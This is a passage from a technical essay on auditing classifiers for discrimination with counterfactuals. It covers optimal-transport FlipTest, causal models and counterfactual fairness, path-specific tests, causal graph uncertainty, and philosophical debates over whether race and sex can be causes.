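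The 1,290 people are about 3% of the black people in the data. Network errors produced at least as large a share in the test with identical groups, but those errors were split almost evenly between the two flipsets, while nearly all the changes here go in one direction.

Black and colleagues compared transport with a causal model by Kusner and colleagues in a law school experiment. The classifier predicted whether a student's first-year grades would be in the top half. Transport found 835 black applicants with an unfavourable prediction whose white counterparts had a favourable one, and the causal model found 811. Neither method found a black applicant with a favourable prediction whose white counterpart had an unfavourable one. Black and colleagues describe the results as nearly identical.

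This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier gave no black applicant a favourable prediction. The opposite flipset therefore had to be empty, and each total is just the number of counterparts with favourable predictions. Two methods could pair people very differently and still get similar totals.

The network's own results also suggest a substantial error. When Black and colleagues mapped black applicants to white counterparts, the prediction became favourable for 835 of 1,008, or 83%. When they mapped white applicants to black counterparts, it became unfavourable for 8,943 of 14,649, or 61%. With exact transport, the two percentages would be equal.

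The two methods also changed people's records by different amounts. Among people in the flipsets, the average difference in score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam, was 1.43 standard deviations under transport and 1.88 under the causal model. Even very similar results on one data set wouldn't show that the methods give similar results in general.

### Adjusting one feature at a time

*The Matrix Reloaded* (Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler method that doesn't require a neural network. It adjusts each numerical feature separately, preserving the person's rank among people with the same recorded outcome. A woman whose testosterone is high for a woman becomes a man whose testosterone is high for a man. A yes-or-no feature changes if its current value is too rare in the new group, so a pregnant woman becomes a man who is not pregnant. It can also change if the value's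 frequency differs between the groups by at least a set threshold, which is 50 percentage points by default.

Mapping each feature separately by rank keeps each column realistic but not necessarily the whole record. Suppose height and weight are closely related among men but only loosely related among women. When men's records are mapped to women's, the new records would keep the close relationship found among men. De Lara and colleagues point out that feature-by-feature mapping can therefore produce records that are not representative of real women.

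Unlike an automatic map, the method lets experts decide which features may change. Pinto and colleagues show how much this matters with a model that predicts complications after heart surgery. Smoking is not one of its inputs, but they could still test the model by turning smokers into non-smokers and adjusting the other features. However, 88% of the smokers were men, so turning a smoker into a non-smoker also made the person more like a woman, for example by reducing their height.

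At first, 22.8% of the smokers whom the model had correctly predicted to recover without complications got the opposite prediction as non-smokers. After Pinto and colleagues removed the link between smoking and sex, the figure rose to 54.5%. The model was the same both times. (The direction is surprising, since smoking is a risk factor for heart and lung disease. It suggests that the model had learned a misleading pattern.)

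They also compared their method with the kind of network FlipTest uses, on a heart disease data set of 581 patients. Of the men the model predicted to have the disease, 54.0% got the opposite prediction as women under their method, compared with 31.7% under the network. Nobody can observe these men as women, so we can't tell from the data which figure is closer to the truth.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) describes another way to audit a model that lacks the sensitive attribute. The method takes a person with an unfavourable prediction and searches for changes to their record that would make the prediction favourable. A separate classifier then predicts the person's sex from the altered record. If the changes that would get rejected women accepted usually also make the classifier predict that they are men, the model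 may be relying on proxies for sex.

For seven standard models trained on Adult, the classifier labeled 77–81% of rejected women's altered records as male, but only 7–10% of rejected men's altered records as female. The gap was slightly wider when the search was limited to real people's records.

But a large gap doesn't prove that a model is unfair. In Adult, the share of men earning more than $50,000 is 20 percentage points higher than the share of women, so the people an accurate model predicts to be high earners will tend to have records that look male. Cornacchia and colleagues also look for what a person would need to change to get a better result, while FlipTest checks how the model treats the person's counterpart.

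### Cost, scale and very different groups

Changing the units can be enough to change who is paired with whom. Suppose a tester wants to pair two women with two men:

| | Years of employment | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | $20,000 |
| Bea | 5 | $10,000 |
| Carl | 7 | $10,000 |
| Dan | 9 | $20,000 |

Matching on employment pairs Ana with Carl and Bea with Dan, while matching on savings pairs Ana with Dan and Bea with Carl. If savings are in tens of thousands of dollars, the squared straight-line distances add up to 34 for the employment pairing and 40 for the savings pairing, so the employment pairing is closer. If savings are in thousands, the totals are 232 and 40, so the savings pairing is closer. FlipTest uses the squared L1 distance, which would give the savings pairing in either case.

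Testers often rescale every feature to have a standard deviation of 1. This removes the effect of units, but it also treats a difference of one standard deviation in savings as equal to one in employment. The tester still has to decide whether that is reasonable, as when choosing a similarity measure for matching real people. Black and colleagues rescaled the policing and hiring data but not the law school data, where LSAT scores dominate the cost because they vary over many more points than college grades.

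The exact pairing can also change when the sample does. Black and colleagues kept one person fixed while repeatedly drawing 499 other people for that person's group and 500 for the other. Both groups had the same distribution, so the person's counterpart should have been similar to them. But the exact pairing had to match them with someone in the new sample, and their counterpart varied a lot from draw to draw. People far from the average also tended to be matched with someone closer to it, especially when there were many features. The network's mapping was much more stable.

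When two groups are very different, the map has to pair some people with counterparts who are unlike them, and a better algorithm can't solve this. In the policing data, Black and colleagues separately tested people whose original risk scores were in the high-risk category. The 629 white people were all quite young, while the ages of the 5,335 black people varied much more. The map therefore had to give some older black people young white counterparts. The classifier rated these counterparts as high risk because they were young, which made the older black people appear to have an advantage. For 102 people, the classifier rated the black person as low risk and the white counterpart as high risk.

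A similar problem can arise whenever a feature is a legitimate reason for different decisions. Black and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial model that predicts risk from prior arrests, which are more common in one group. FlipTest put 2,572 of that group's 10,000 people in a flipset because it compared them with people who had fewer arrests. Black and colleagues say that if arrests really are a strong indicator of risk, it makes more sense to compare people with similar numbers of arrests.

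### When transport gives the causal answer

FlipTest makes no causal claim. A transported counterpart shows who holds a similar place in the other group, which may differ from what this person would have been like as a member of it. De Lara and colleagues worked out conditions under which the two coincide:

- No feature in the record affects the sensitive attribute, and the attribute and the features have no hidden causes in common.
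- A person's group and features are enough to determine all the background factors that shaped those features.
- The causal change is the gradient of a convex function. With one feature, this means that it preserves people's ranks.

They also require the features to vary continuously, which categories such as occupation don't.

For example, a linear model in which the attribute adds a fixed amount to each feature meets these conditions. If the lender's applicants follow X = 10 − 4A + U, where U is a background factor with the same distribution in both groups, changing A from 1 to 0 adds four years. Transport also adds four years, so both methods give the applicant eleven years.

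The methods can give different results if the attribute's effect varies from person to person. In an example by De Lara and colleagues, the attribute has no effect on one feature, x₁, but adds x₁² to another, x₂. Under the causal method, someone with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5 would keep x₁ = 3 but have x₂ = 14. This rule isn't the gradient of any function, so the optimal transport map can't match it for everyone and has to change x₁ for some people.

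*What is a good matching of probability measures?* (De Lara and Ganassali, 2025) compares optimal transport with two other maps that preserve ranks in a different sense. One puts the features in order and matches people by rank on the first feature. It then matches the second feature by rank among people with the same value of the first, and so on. The other maps both groups to a common reference distribution and pairs people who land at the same point. All three maps agree when there is one feature but generally differ when there are more.

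With three or more groups, using optimal transport to map a person from group A to group B and then to group C may give a different result from mapping them directly from A to C. The two alternatives don't have this problem. Causal models that meet the second condition don't either, because they keep the same background factors throughout. But De Lara and Ganassali stress that no experiment can show which map gives an individual's true counterfactual, since nobody can observe the same person in two groups.

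De Lara and colleagues consider the first condition almost always met in fairness problems, because the features in a record don't cause someone's sex or race. But it can fail because of who ends up in the data. If the lender's groups differ only because of its advertising, for example, the background factor U has a different distribution in each group, and the causal answer for the applicant is seven years. The transport map still gives eleven, because it depends only on the observed distributions in the two groups.

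## Using a causal model to carry the change through to other features

Optimal transport gives the applicant to the invented lender eleven years of employment in group 0, whatever caused the gap between the groups. To use a causal model, the tester must state the cause, which then determines the applicant's record in the other group.

A structural causal model has three parts. V is the set of observed variables, here the group A and the years of employment X. U is the set of background factors, which affect the observed variables but are not affected by them. F is a set of equations, one for each observed variable. Kusner and colleagues, who take the framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, write each equation as

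Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the variable's direct causes among the observed variables and Uᵢ for its background factors. The causes are always on the right. Ordinary algebra would let us rearrange an equation for X into one for A, but in a causal model that would mean that employment determines a person's group. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph.

Suppose that belonging to group 1 shortens people's employment by four years:

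X = 10 − 4A + U.

U covers everything else that affects employment. It is independent of A and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The causal counterfactual for the applicant, who has A = 1 and X = 7, takes three steps:

1. Abduction works out the background factors from the record: U = 7 − 10 + 4 = 1.
2. Action replaces the equation for A with A = 0 and leaves the equation for X alone.
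3. Prediction calculates the rest of the record: X = 10 − 0 + 1 = 11.

Model 1, the eight-year rule, rejects the actual applicant but would approve the same person in group 0. Its decision changes for everyone whose U is at least −2 but less than 2, which is 95.4% of people in either group, even though its flip rate is 0. Model 2 approves people whose X + 4A is at least 11. This total equals 10 + U in both groups, so the decision depends only on U and never changes, even though the flip rate is about 50%.

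The two tests give different results because a flip keeps X at seven years, and in group 0 seven years means U = −3. Under this causal model, the flipped record belongs to someone whose background factors are much less favourable than the applicant's.

### When the flipped record is the right one

Now suppose that the groups are two religions, and that a person's home region determines both their religion and their chances of steady work. Let C be 1 for the region with fewer steady jobs and 0 for the other. The equations are A = C and X = 10 − 4C + U, and the data on A and X look exactly as before.

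Abduction gives C = 1 and U = 1. The action step then sets A to 0. *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (Zennaro and Ivanovska, 2018) explains that this step also removes every arrow that points into A. Changing the applicant's religion therefore doesn't move them to the other region, and X = 10 − 4 + 1 = 7. The causal counterfactual is the same as the flipped record. Model 1 now passes and Model 2 fails.

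This record is as rare as it was before, and if the lender also recorded region, it would match nobody. But it correctly describes what would have happened to the applicant, while the record with eleven years does not, even though it is ordinary for group 0. A plausibility check can detect that a record is rare, but not that it is causally wrong. A causally correct record can still be so unusual that the model's prediction for it is an extrapolation.

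The definition doesn't require the tester to change region along with religion, though doing so would give the applicant eleven years again. One argument for changing both comes from Kusner and colleagues, who say that the causes of a sensitive attribute should usually be treated as sensitive too, and give the example of a mother's race. But in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), one of Kusner's co-authors, calls the choice of sensitive attributes a value judgement that no procedure should make automatically.

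### Counterfactual fairness and what it holds constant

Write Ŷ(A ← a) for the model's prediction after the three steps with A set to a. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a,

P(Ŷ(A ← a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A ← a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other value a′. Both sides start from the same person's actual record, and only the value given to A differs. The definition uses probabilities because a record often doesn't determine the background factors exactly, so abduction gives a range of possible values.

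People often confuse this definition with an attribute flip. In a recent survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) say that a loan decision should stay the same if the applicant's race or gender were different, "provided all other attributes remain constant". Kusner and colleagues instead hold constant only what A does not affect. The two versions agree if A affects none of the model's other inputs, as in the story about religion and region.

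A simple way to build a counterfactually fair model is to use only inputs that A doesn't affect. These can include estimates of the background factors. A model that uses features affected by A can also be counterfactually fair if the effects cancel out, as they do in Model 2.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate such cancelling with a car insurer. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. People of one race, A = 1, like red cars more than others do but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. With simple numbers, let the liking for red cars be X = A + U and the accident risk be Y = U. If the groups are the same size and U has variance 1, the best linear prediction from X alone rises by

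1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.8

for each unit of X, where 0.25 is the variance of A. A driver with A = 1 would have had an X one unit lower in the other group, so the insurer overstates their risk by 0.8 compared with its prediction for them in that group. If the insurer adds race to the regression, the best prediction becomes X − A, which equals U. The model is now both fair and more accurate, but an attribute flip would flag it, because changing A alone changes the prediction by 1.

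Adding the attribute as an input doesn't always work. Kusner and colleagues also describe a city that predicts arrests from people's race and neighbourhood. Because housing is segregated, race affects where people live, and heavier policing in some neighbourhoods leads to more arrests there. Race therefore affects the arrests the model learns to predict, and an accurate regression on both inputs reproduces this effect.

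### Predicting law school grades

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach by predicting first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. Black and colleagues later used the same data to compare FlipTest with a causal model. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected both college grades and LSAT scores, so they couldn't use either measure directly and built two causal models instead.

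The first assumes that each student has an unobserved level of knowledge, K, that is independent of race and sex. K, race and sex together affect college grades, LSAT scores and first-year grades. For college grades, for example, the model is a normal distribution with mean

b + w₁K + w₂R + w₃S,

where R is race, S is sex, and the data determine b and the weights. Abduction gives a range of likely values of K for each student, and the predictor uses only K.

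The second model has no knowledge variable. It predicts each student's college grades and LSAT score from race and sex, then calculates how far the actual results are above or below these predictions. These differences, called residuals, are the inputs for predicting first-year grades.

| Inputs to the predictor | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| College grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
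| College grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Residuals | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The two fair predictors' errors are 5% and 6% larger than the first predictor's. But these errors are measured against actual first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues also consider biased, so a fair predictor's results should differ from them to some extent.

They also checked the two ordinary predictors for counterfactual fairness. Changing a student's race shifted the predictions, but changing sex made little difference, because the fitted model gives sex only a small effect on grades and test scores. These results assume that the knowledge model is true and may be wrong if it isn't.

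Removing the effects of race can also remove information about what will happen. Silva considers a business owner who may face prejudice from the local community. The prejudice makes the business more likely to fail, but a counterfactually fair prediction won't treat the owner differently because of it, so the owner may get a loan they can't repay. Silva suggests that lenders could screen out extreme risks separately, and that governments or charities could bear some of the cost when such businesses fail. This seems reasonable, but it depends on institutions that a model's developer doesn't control.

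### Deciding which effects may stand

Counterfactual fairness in its basic form removes every effect of the sensitive attribute A, even effects that seem acceptable. Kusner and colleagues discuss a version of a 1970s case in which women who applied to the University of California, Berkeley were more likely than men to be rejected. Women tended to choose more competitive courses. If they chose freely, a tester might accept the effect of that choice on admissions but still object if the university treated men and women differently within a course.

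A path-specific test carries a change in A through only the causal chains that the tester considers unfair. It leaves features that A affects in an acceptable way, such as the choice of course, at their actual values. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call these features "resolving variables" in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017).

For an invented example, let A = 1 for women, and suppose sex affects both weekly hours and annual salary in thousands of dollars:

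hours = 40 − 5A + N₁

salary = hours − 6A + N₂

For a woman who works 35 hours and earns $29,000, the background factors N₁ and N₂ are both 0. Her record as a man depends on which features the tester treats as resolving.

| Resolving variables | Hours | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Hours and salary | 35 | $29,000 |
| Hours | 35 | $35,000 |
| None | 40 | $40,000 |

The first row is the attribute flip, which in effect treats every feature as resolving.

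If hours are resolving, a lender can pass the test by adding $6,000 to women's salaries before scoring them. Kilbertus and colleagues give the general rule for linear models. If A changes a feature directly by α, and that feature has weight λ in the score, the lender adds −λαA to the score. Here α is −6 (in thousands of dollars) and λ is 1, so the added term is +6A.

A lender that can't use sex as an input can't make this correction. It would have to drop salary from the score, which would also remove the hours-dependent part that the tester had accepted. Kilbertus and colleagues show that, in general, a model without access to A can't remove the unacceptable effects unless it also removes some acceptable ones.

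The data don't show which variables should be resolving. Women may work shorter hours by choice or because they do more unpaid care, and people can disagree about whether a lender should take either reason into account. This gives a developer some room to choose the result. For instance, if the invented lender declares years of employment to be resolving, the applicant keeps seven years and Model 1 passes.

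### Counterfactual situation testing

In their version of situation testing, Alvarez and Ruggieri compare a woman with men who resemble her causal counterfactual. They tried it on artificial loan data in which being female lowers a person's salary and bank balance. One woman in the data earns 35,000, but her counterfactual earns 50,796 and has a balance of 13,852, so the test compares her with men whose salaries and balances are close to those figures.

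A higher salary doesn't guarantee a different decision. The bank approves applicants if their salary plus five times their balance exceeds 225,000. In this woman's counterfactual, that total is only about 120,000, so the bank would still have rejected her if she had been a man.

For women as a whole, the rejection rate was 60.9% on their actual records and 38.7% on their counterfactual ones, close to the 39.2% for men. The table shows the share of women, or of non-white applicants, for whom each method found discrimination. The law school columns use real applicants but an invented admissions rule based on college grades and LSAT scores. Each group has k neighbours.

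| Method | Loans, k = 15 | Loans, k = 100 | Law school, race, k = 15 | Law school, sex, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 3.2% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 16.8% | 23.1% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Person and counterfactual only | 22.0% | 22.0% | 6.6% | 0.6% |

The two kinds of situation testing differ greatly for loans. In the law school data, they differ greatly for race but hardly at all for sex, which fits Kusner and colleagues' finding that sex has little effect on grades and scores there.

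The counts include every case where the gap in rejection rates was above zero, even if it came from a single extra rejection among 15 people. Alvarez and Ruggieri also calculate margins of error, and chance could explain the gap for four of the ten women whose results they list.

Alvarez and Ruggieri also tried adding each woman and her counterfactual to the two groups. With k = 15, this found 420 women in the loan data, including all 376 whose rejection would have become an approval had they been men. According to the causal model, the other 44 would still have been rejected as men. Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that such cases matter because a decision on a borderline applicant may hide a pattern among similar people. But one could also call them false alarms, since the causal model is the reason for comparing these women with those men.

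### When the causal graph is unknown

The discussion so far has assumed that the tester knows the causal graph. In practice, there are far too many possible graphs to check by hand. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) puts the number for ten variables at 4.2 × 10¹⁸.

Causal discovery algorithms narrow the choice of causal graph by testing which variables are statistically independent, but several graphs can imply the same pattern. For example, if P affects Q and Q affects R, then P and R are independent among people with the same Q. The same is true if Q affects both P and R.

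Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, work with all the graphs that remain possible. They sort the features into those that A affects in every graph, in none, or only in some. A cautious model uses only the features that A affects in none. They also prove that if nothing in the graph causes A, no features fall in the last group, and the tester can choose features as if the whole graph were known. The result is useful for sex and race, but it assumes no hidden common causes and no selection bias.

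Valério and colleagues measure how much uncertainty about the causal graph affects a test's result. They resample the training data many times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample and list every graph compatible with its output. They then fit equations to each graph, calculate each person's counterfactual and record how often the tested model's prediction changes. The spread of these rates shows how much the result depends on the graph.

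One test used 1,000 artificial records with a sensitive attribute and two other features. With no prior knowledge, 100 resamples produced 327 causal graphs. Ruling out any effect of the two features on the sensitive attribute reduced the number to 109. For a logistic regression, the average variance in a person's counterfactual score fell from 0.0126 to 0.0006. On Adult and on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending, the method detected well-known biases with high confidence, even with little prior knowledge.

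A narrow range can still be misleading if the prior knowledge is wrong, because the range reflects only the graphs that the tester has allowed. When Valério and colleagues ruled out an effect of A on one feature in the artificial data, the measured discrimination fell but the range stayed narrow.

Another option is to ask experts for the causal graph. Zennaro and Ivanovska combine several experts' graphs by voting on each arrow, and remove the sensitive attribute A and everything it affects to get a fair predictor. If the majority leaves out a real arrow, though, the predictor may still use a feature that A affects.

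### Hidden common causes

Most of these methods assume that the tester has measured every common cause of the variables in the graph. Alvarez and Ruggieri warn that this assumption is hard to test, and the region example shows how much it matters.

The truth may also lie between that story and the one in which A causes the whole gap. Suppose religion causes b years of the four-year gap and region causes the rest:

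X = 10 − bA − (4 − b)C + U.

A and C are always equal here, so every b from 0 to 4 produces the same data. However, the applicant's causal counterfactual has 7 + b years, so it depends on b. The table shows how often the decision changes for people in group 1.

| Years of the gap caused by A | Applicant's years in group 0 | Decisions changed, Model 1 | Decisions changed, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
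| 0 | 7 | 0% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 8 | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 9 | 47.7% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 81.9% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 11 | 95.4% | 0% |

Each model passes at one end of the range, and both fail everywhere in between. A tester who suspects a hidden cause should report such a range instead of a single figure. Because of the same overlap problem, recording region would help the tester separate the effects of region and religion only if some people in each region belonged to the other religion.

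### Equations that no experiment can tell apart

Even with the right graph and no hidden causes, the data may not determine the counterfactual. Kusner and colleagues point out that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations and experiments. Silva gives an example that we can apply to the lender. Let each person have two background factors, one for each group:

X = 10 + U₀ in group 0, and X = 6 + U₁ in group 1.

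Both factors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. Earlier we assumed a single factor that worked the same way in both groups, which corresponds to ρ = 1. But someone's strengths might be more useful in one group than the other, for example if employers value different qualities in men and women.

For the applicant, U₁ = 1. In group 0, their years of employment would follow a normal distribution with mean 10 + ρ and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 1, they would have exactly eleven years and Model 2 would approve them. If ρ = 0.9, the chance of approval would be 41%, and if ρ = 0, it would be 16%. The chance drops so sharply because the applicant is exactly at Model 2's cut-off.

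No experiment can measure ρ, because we can observe only one of each person's two possible employment histories. Kusner and colleagues therefore advise treating the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures and suggest requiring approximate fairness under several competing models at once.

### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

In the original story, Model 2 is counterfactually fair and also approves 15.9% of each group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness implies parity when a model's predictions depend only on background factors that are independent of A, because the predictions must then have the same distribution in every group.

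For the other direction, they take any predictor that satisfies parity and call its output u. They treat u as a background factor and define a new predictor that returns u. Changing A doesn't change u, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair under this trivial causal model. If parity and counterfactual fairness were equivalent, developers could skip the causal modelling and aim for equal rates.

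Rosenblatt and Witter also compared the methods on the law school data. One of their simple alternatives gives each student the score that matches their within-group rank in the whole population. Its error was 0.921, against 0.936 for the knowledge model and 0.908 for the residual model. The residual model clearly failed a test of demographic parity (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). Subtracting the score expected for someone's race and sex can equalise group averages but leave other differences between the groups.

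Silva replies that the first implication holds only in special cases and that the second is false. The lender example contains a counterexample to each. In the story about religion and region, Model 1 is counterfactually fair but approves 97.7% of one group and 2.3% of the other, because region is a background factor that is not independent of A. Model 2 always satisfies parity but isn't counterfactually fair if ρ is less than 1. (Silva's own counterexample standardises X within each group, and Model 2 approves exactly those whose standardised value is at least 1.) Silva also objects that labelling a predictor's output as a background factor doesn't make it a cause of anything in the person's record.

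Silva is right about the definitions, and Rosenblatt and Witter partly anticipate the point. They acknowledge an earlier proof that parity needn't imply counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given, and say their result applies when someone can choose the causal model. A developer who supplies both the predictor and the causal model can therefore make any predictor with parity pass a test of counterfactual fairness, much as a developer who chooses the transport plan can. For this reason, an auditor should ask for evidence for the causal model that doesn't come from the predictor.

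Rosenblatt and Witter's results also show how much the causal model matters for individuals. They ranked 40 randomly chosen black men by predicted grades, and the order differed greatly between the knowledge model and the residual model.

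## Deciding what changing someone's race or sex means

A causal model can be wrong about what a person's record would have looked like in another group. Some critics argue that, for race and sex, there is often no correct record to find, because "What if this applicant had been white?" has no definite meaning until someone decides what being white involves.

### Can race be a cause?

An early version of this objection comes from statistics. In an experiment, the effect of a treatment on a person u is

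Y(u, treated) − Y(u, untreated),

the difference between the person's outcome with the treatment and the same person's outcome without it. If the treatment is an aspirin, both outcomes make sense, although nobody can observe both. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that race and sex don't fit this scheme. They are attributes, and he thought that something whose attribute changed would no longer be the same thing. Holland and another statistician, Donald Rubin, are known for the slogan "no causation without manipulation".

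Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a related problem with timing. If people acquire their race at birth, almost everything else in their records comes later and may partly result from it. Comparing only people with the same education and job history therefore removes some of the effect the tester wants to measure.

Race may still be a cause even though nobody can change a person's race in practice. The Moon causes tides, and nobody can move it either. Pearl and others argue that practical limits on what we can manipulate are no reason to deny that something is a cause, according to *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020). The economist James Heckman similarly accused Holland of confusing the difficulty of measuring an effect with the difficulty of defining it.

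Kohler-Hausmann accepts this point but objects that race isn't a separate trait that could change on its own, even in a thought experiment. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. The make-up changes how other people see him. But if Murphy had been white all his life, his education, speech and sense of humour might have been different, so there is no white Eddie Murphy who is otherwise the same.

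Kohler-Hausmann compares this with asking how it affects a country to be Germany instead of Uruguay. To isolate "Germanness", one would have to remove history, institutions, culture and language, which would leave nothing recognisable. She is a constructivist about race, which means she thinks social practices such as slavery and segregation created racial categories. Skin colour helps people recognise the categories but isn't what they consist of.

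She concludes that racial discrimination can't simply mean a decision that race caused. Identifying it requires an account of what racial categories are and a moral view of how people should be treated given what those categories are. She deliberately leaves both to others. She also accepts that sending employers matched applicants of different races can reveal discrimination. In her view, this works because most people agree that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, which is a moral judgement.

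An attribute flip still shows whether the model's output depends on the race column. The objection applies when a tester describes that dependence as the effect of being black.

### Features that sex causes and features that are part of it

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish causal relations from constitutive ones. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the rock and the window exist independently of each other. A water molecule consists of hydrogen and oxygen atoms, so they don't cause it in this way. Similarly, belief in the resurrection of Christ is arguably part of what Catholicism is. Individual Catholics may doubt it, but a religion without it would be a different religion, possibly with different effects.

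Causal models assume modularity, meaning that one equation can change while the others stay the same. This assumption let the tester set the lender's applicant to group 0 without changing the equation for employment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity does not hold for sex.

They use the Berkeley admissions case, in which the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, but the gap disappeared within departments. To measure the direct effect of sex in one department, a causal analyst might calculate

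P(admit | do(sex = male, department = maths)) − P(admit | do(sex = female, department = maths)),

where "do" means setting a value instead of observing it. The analyst assumes that sex and maths would keep their present meanings however many women applied. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of maths with men is part of what sex means in society. If women applied as often as men, that meaning would change, and so might the way admissions staff treat women.

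Suppose a hiring model doesn't use sex as an input but deducts five points from applicants who attended a women's college. A tester wants to know how the model would score a particular graduate of such a college if she were a man.

If sex affects which college a person attends, the tester predicts where the woman would have studied as a man and enters that college, which might be better or worse than her actual one. The tester could instead decide that sex may legitimately influence the choice of college, and leave the college unchanged. The score then stays the same, so the deduction appears to be based on her college rather than her sex.

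If attending a women's college is part of what sex means as a social category, changing a woman's recorded sex but keeping her college changes only part of what the tester means by sex. A better comparison also replaces the college with a mixed or men's college of equal academic standing. The tester then has to judge which colleges are equally good, but doesn't need to predict where she would have gone had she been a man.

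The claim is about the social category, as with Catholicism and its beliefs. It doesn't imply that attending a women's college makes someone a woman, and most women never attend one.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't offer a general test for which features are constitutive. For example, women's shorter careers could be an effect of sex, or the expectation that women will care for children could be part of what sex means. If nearly every feature is constitutive, the tester has almost nothing to hold fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also say that acting on a constitutive feature is not always wrong, so knowing which features are constitutive wouldn't settle whether a decision is fair.

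Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's case against modularity is also stronger for large changes than for small ones. If every woman applied to study maths, the subject's reputation would probably change, but it won't change because a tester alters one woman's application. They agree that such individual changes are possible, but doubt that the results show the effect of sex in general. An auditor who only wants to know how one model treats one application doesn't need to know that general effect.

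### Which alternative world is closest?

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) raises a different problem with the example of Nora, an imagined Latina applicant whom a university rejects. On a theory associated with the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, the university would have admitted Nora if she had not been Latina provided that it admits her in the worlds most similar to ours in which she is not Latina. The answer therefore depends on which worlds count as most similar.

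The two answers for the invented lender's applicant result from the same choice. In group 0, the applicant would have seven years of employment if we keep as many entries in the record as possible, but could have eleven if we keep the same background factors.

Lewis proposed ranking worlds first by whether they avoid large violations of the laws of nature, then by how much of actual history they match, then by whether they avoid small violations, and last by rough similarity in particular facts. Matching history favours a late change, in which the applicant switches groups just before the decision and everything earlier stays the same. The applicant would then still have seven years. But Kohler-Hausmann argues that a sudden switch makes little sense for race, and a change at birth would preserve much less of the person's history. Kasirzadeh and Smart say that applying Lewis's rules to social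 categories needs further research.

Even with a causal model, someone has to decide what changing a person's race or sex means. Pearl suggests that people can agree on what counts as similar because they share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people in different social positions may have different models. They recommend that designers say what they take race to be, whom they consulted, what they hold fixed and why. Designers should also check whether evaluating the counterfactual by a different method changes the answer.

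These questions are useful, but part of the criticism is mistaken because Kasirzadeh and Smart confuse counterfactual fairness with changing only the sensitive attribute. Alvarez and Ruggieri point out that causal counterfactuals also change the features the attribute affects, and they present their own method as a way to act on Kohler-Hausmann's critique. This answers the complaint that testers hold too much fixed, but not the constitutive objection, because drawing a causal arrow from sex to attending a women's college still means treating the two as separate.

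### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) consider changing a decision-maker's perception of a person's race instead of the person's actual race. The treatment is applied to the decision-maker at the moment he or she first perceives the person's race, so everything before that moment can stay fixed.

The moment chosen for the change can decide which evidence counts. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case where the US government accused a North Carolina sheriff's office of discriminating against Latino drivers. The government's expert analysed 20,059 forms from traffic stops. The judge found the evidence unsatisfactory, partly because the expert had not controlled for factors such as how drivers reacted to the police. But if officers had already noticed a driver's ethnicity, their treatment of the driver could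 have provoked the reaction, and controlling for the reaction might hide discrimination. If a prosecutor first learns the driver's ethnicity from the file, the reaction has already happened by then and could stay fixed.

The approach ignores any disadvantage that arose before the chosen moment. Greiner says in *Timing Is Everything* that it works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for earlier events. The law usually excuses employers in this way when they hire, because they aren't responsible for discrimination by an applicant's school. Greiner contrasts this with a university that spends less on women's sports because its female students are less interested. Earlier stereotypes may have shaped the students' interests, and we may want the university to counteract those stereotypes.

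It is also unclear what a perception of race includes. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) imagine a society that believes in witches. An experimenter shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a stick. In one version she has warts and a pointed hat. The experimenter might describe the two versions as the same behaviour by a witch and a non-witch, but the viewers may see a witch casting a spell in one and a woman talking to herself in the other.

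Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite psychological research suggesting that race can work similarly. Observers are more likely to see a push as violent if they think the person pushing is black. If perceiving someone as black also brings beliefs about poverty or crime, a researcher who holds those beliefs fixed removes part of the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't say this is always a mistake. A researcher may have a moral reason to compare people who seem equally wealthy, but should state that reason instead of presenting the choice as purely statistical.

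A scoring model has no beliefs of this kind, but people often produce its inputs. If an interviewer rates applicants and a model uses the ratings, changing the recorded sex afterwards can't remove any bias from the interviewer's ratings.

### Changing one component at a time

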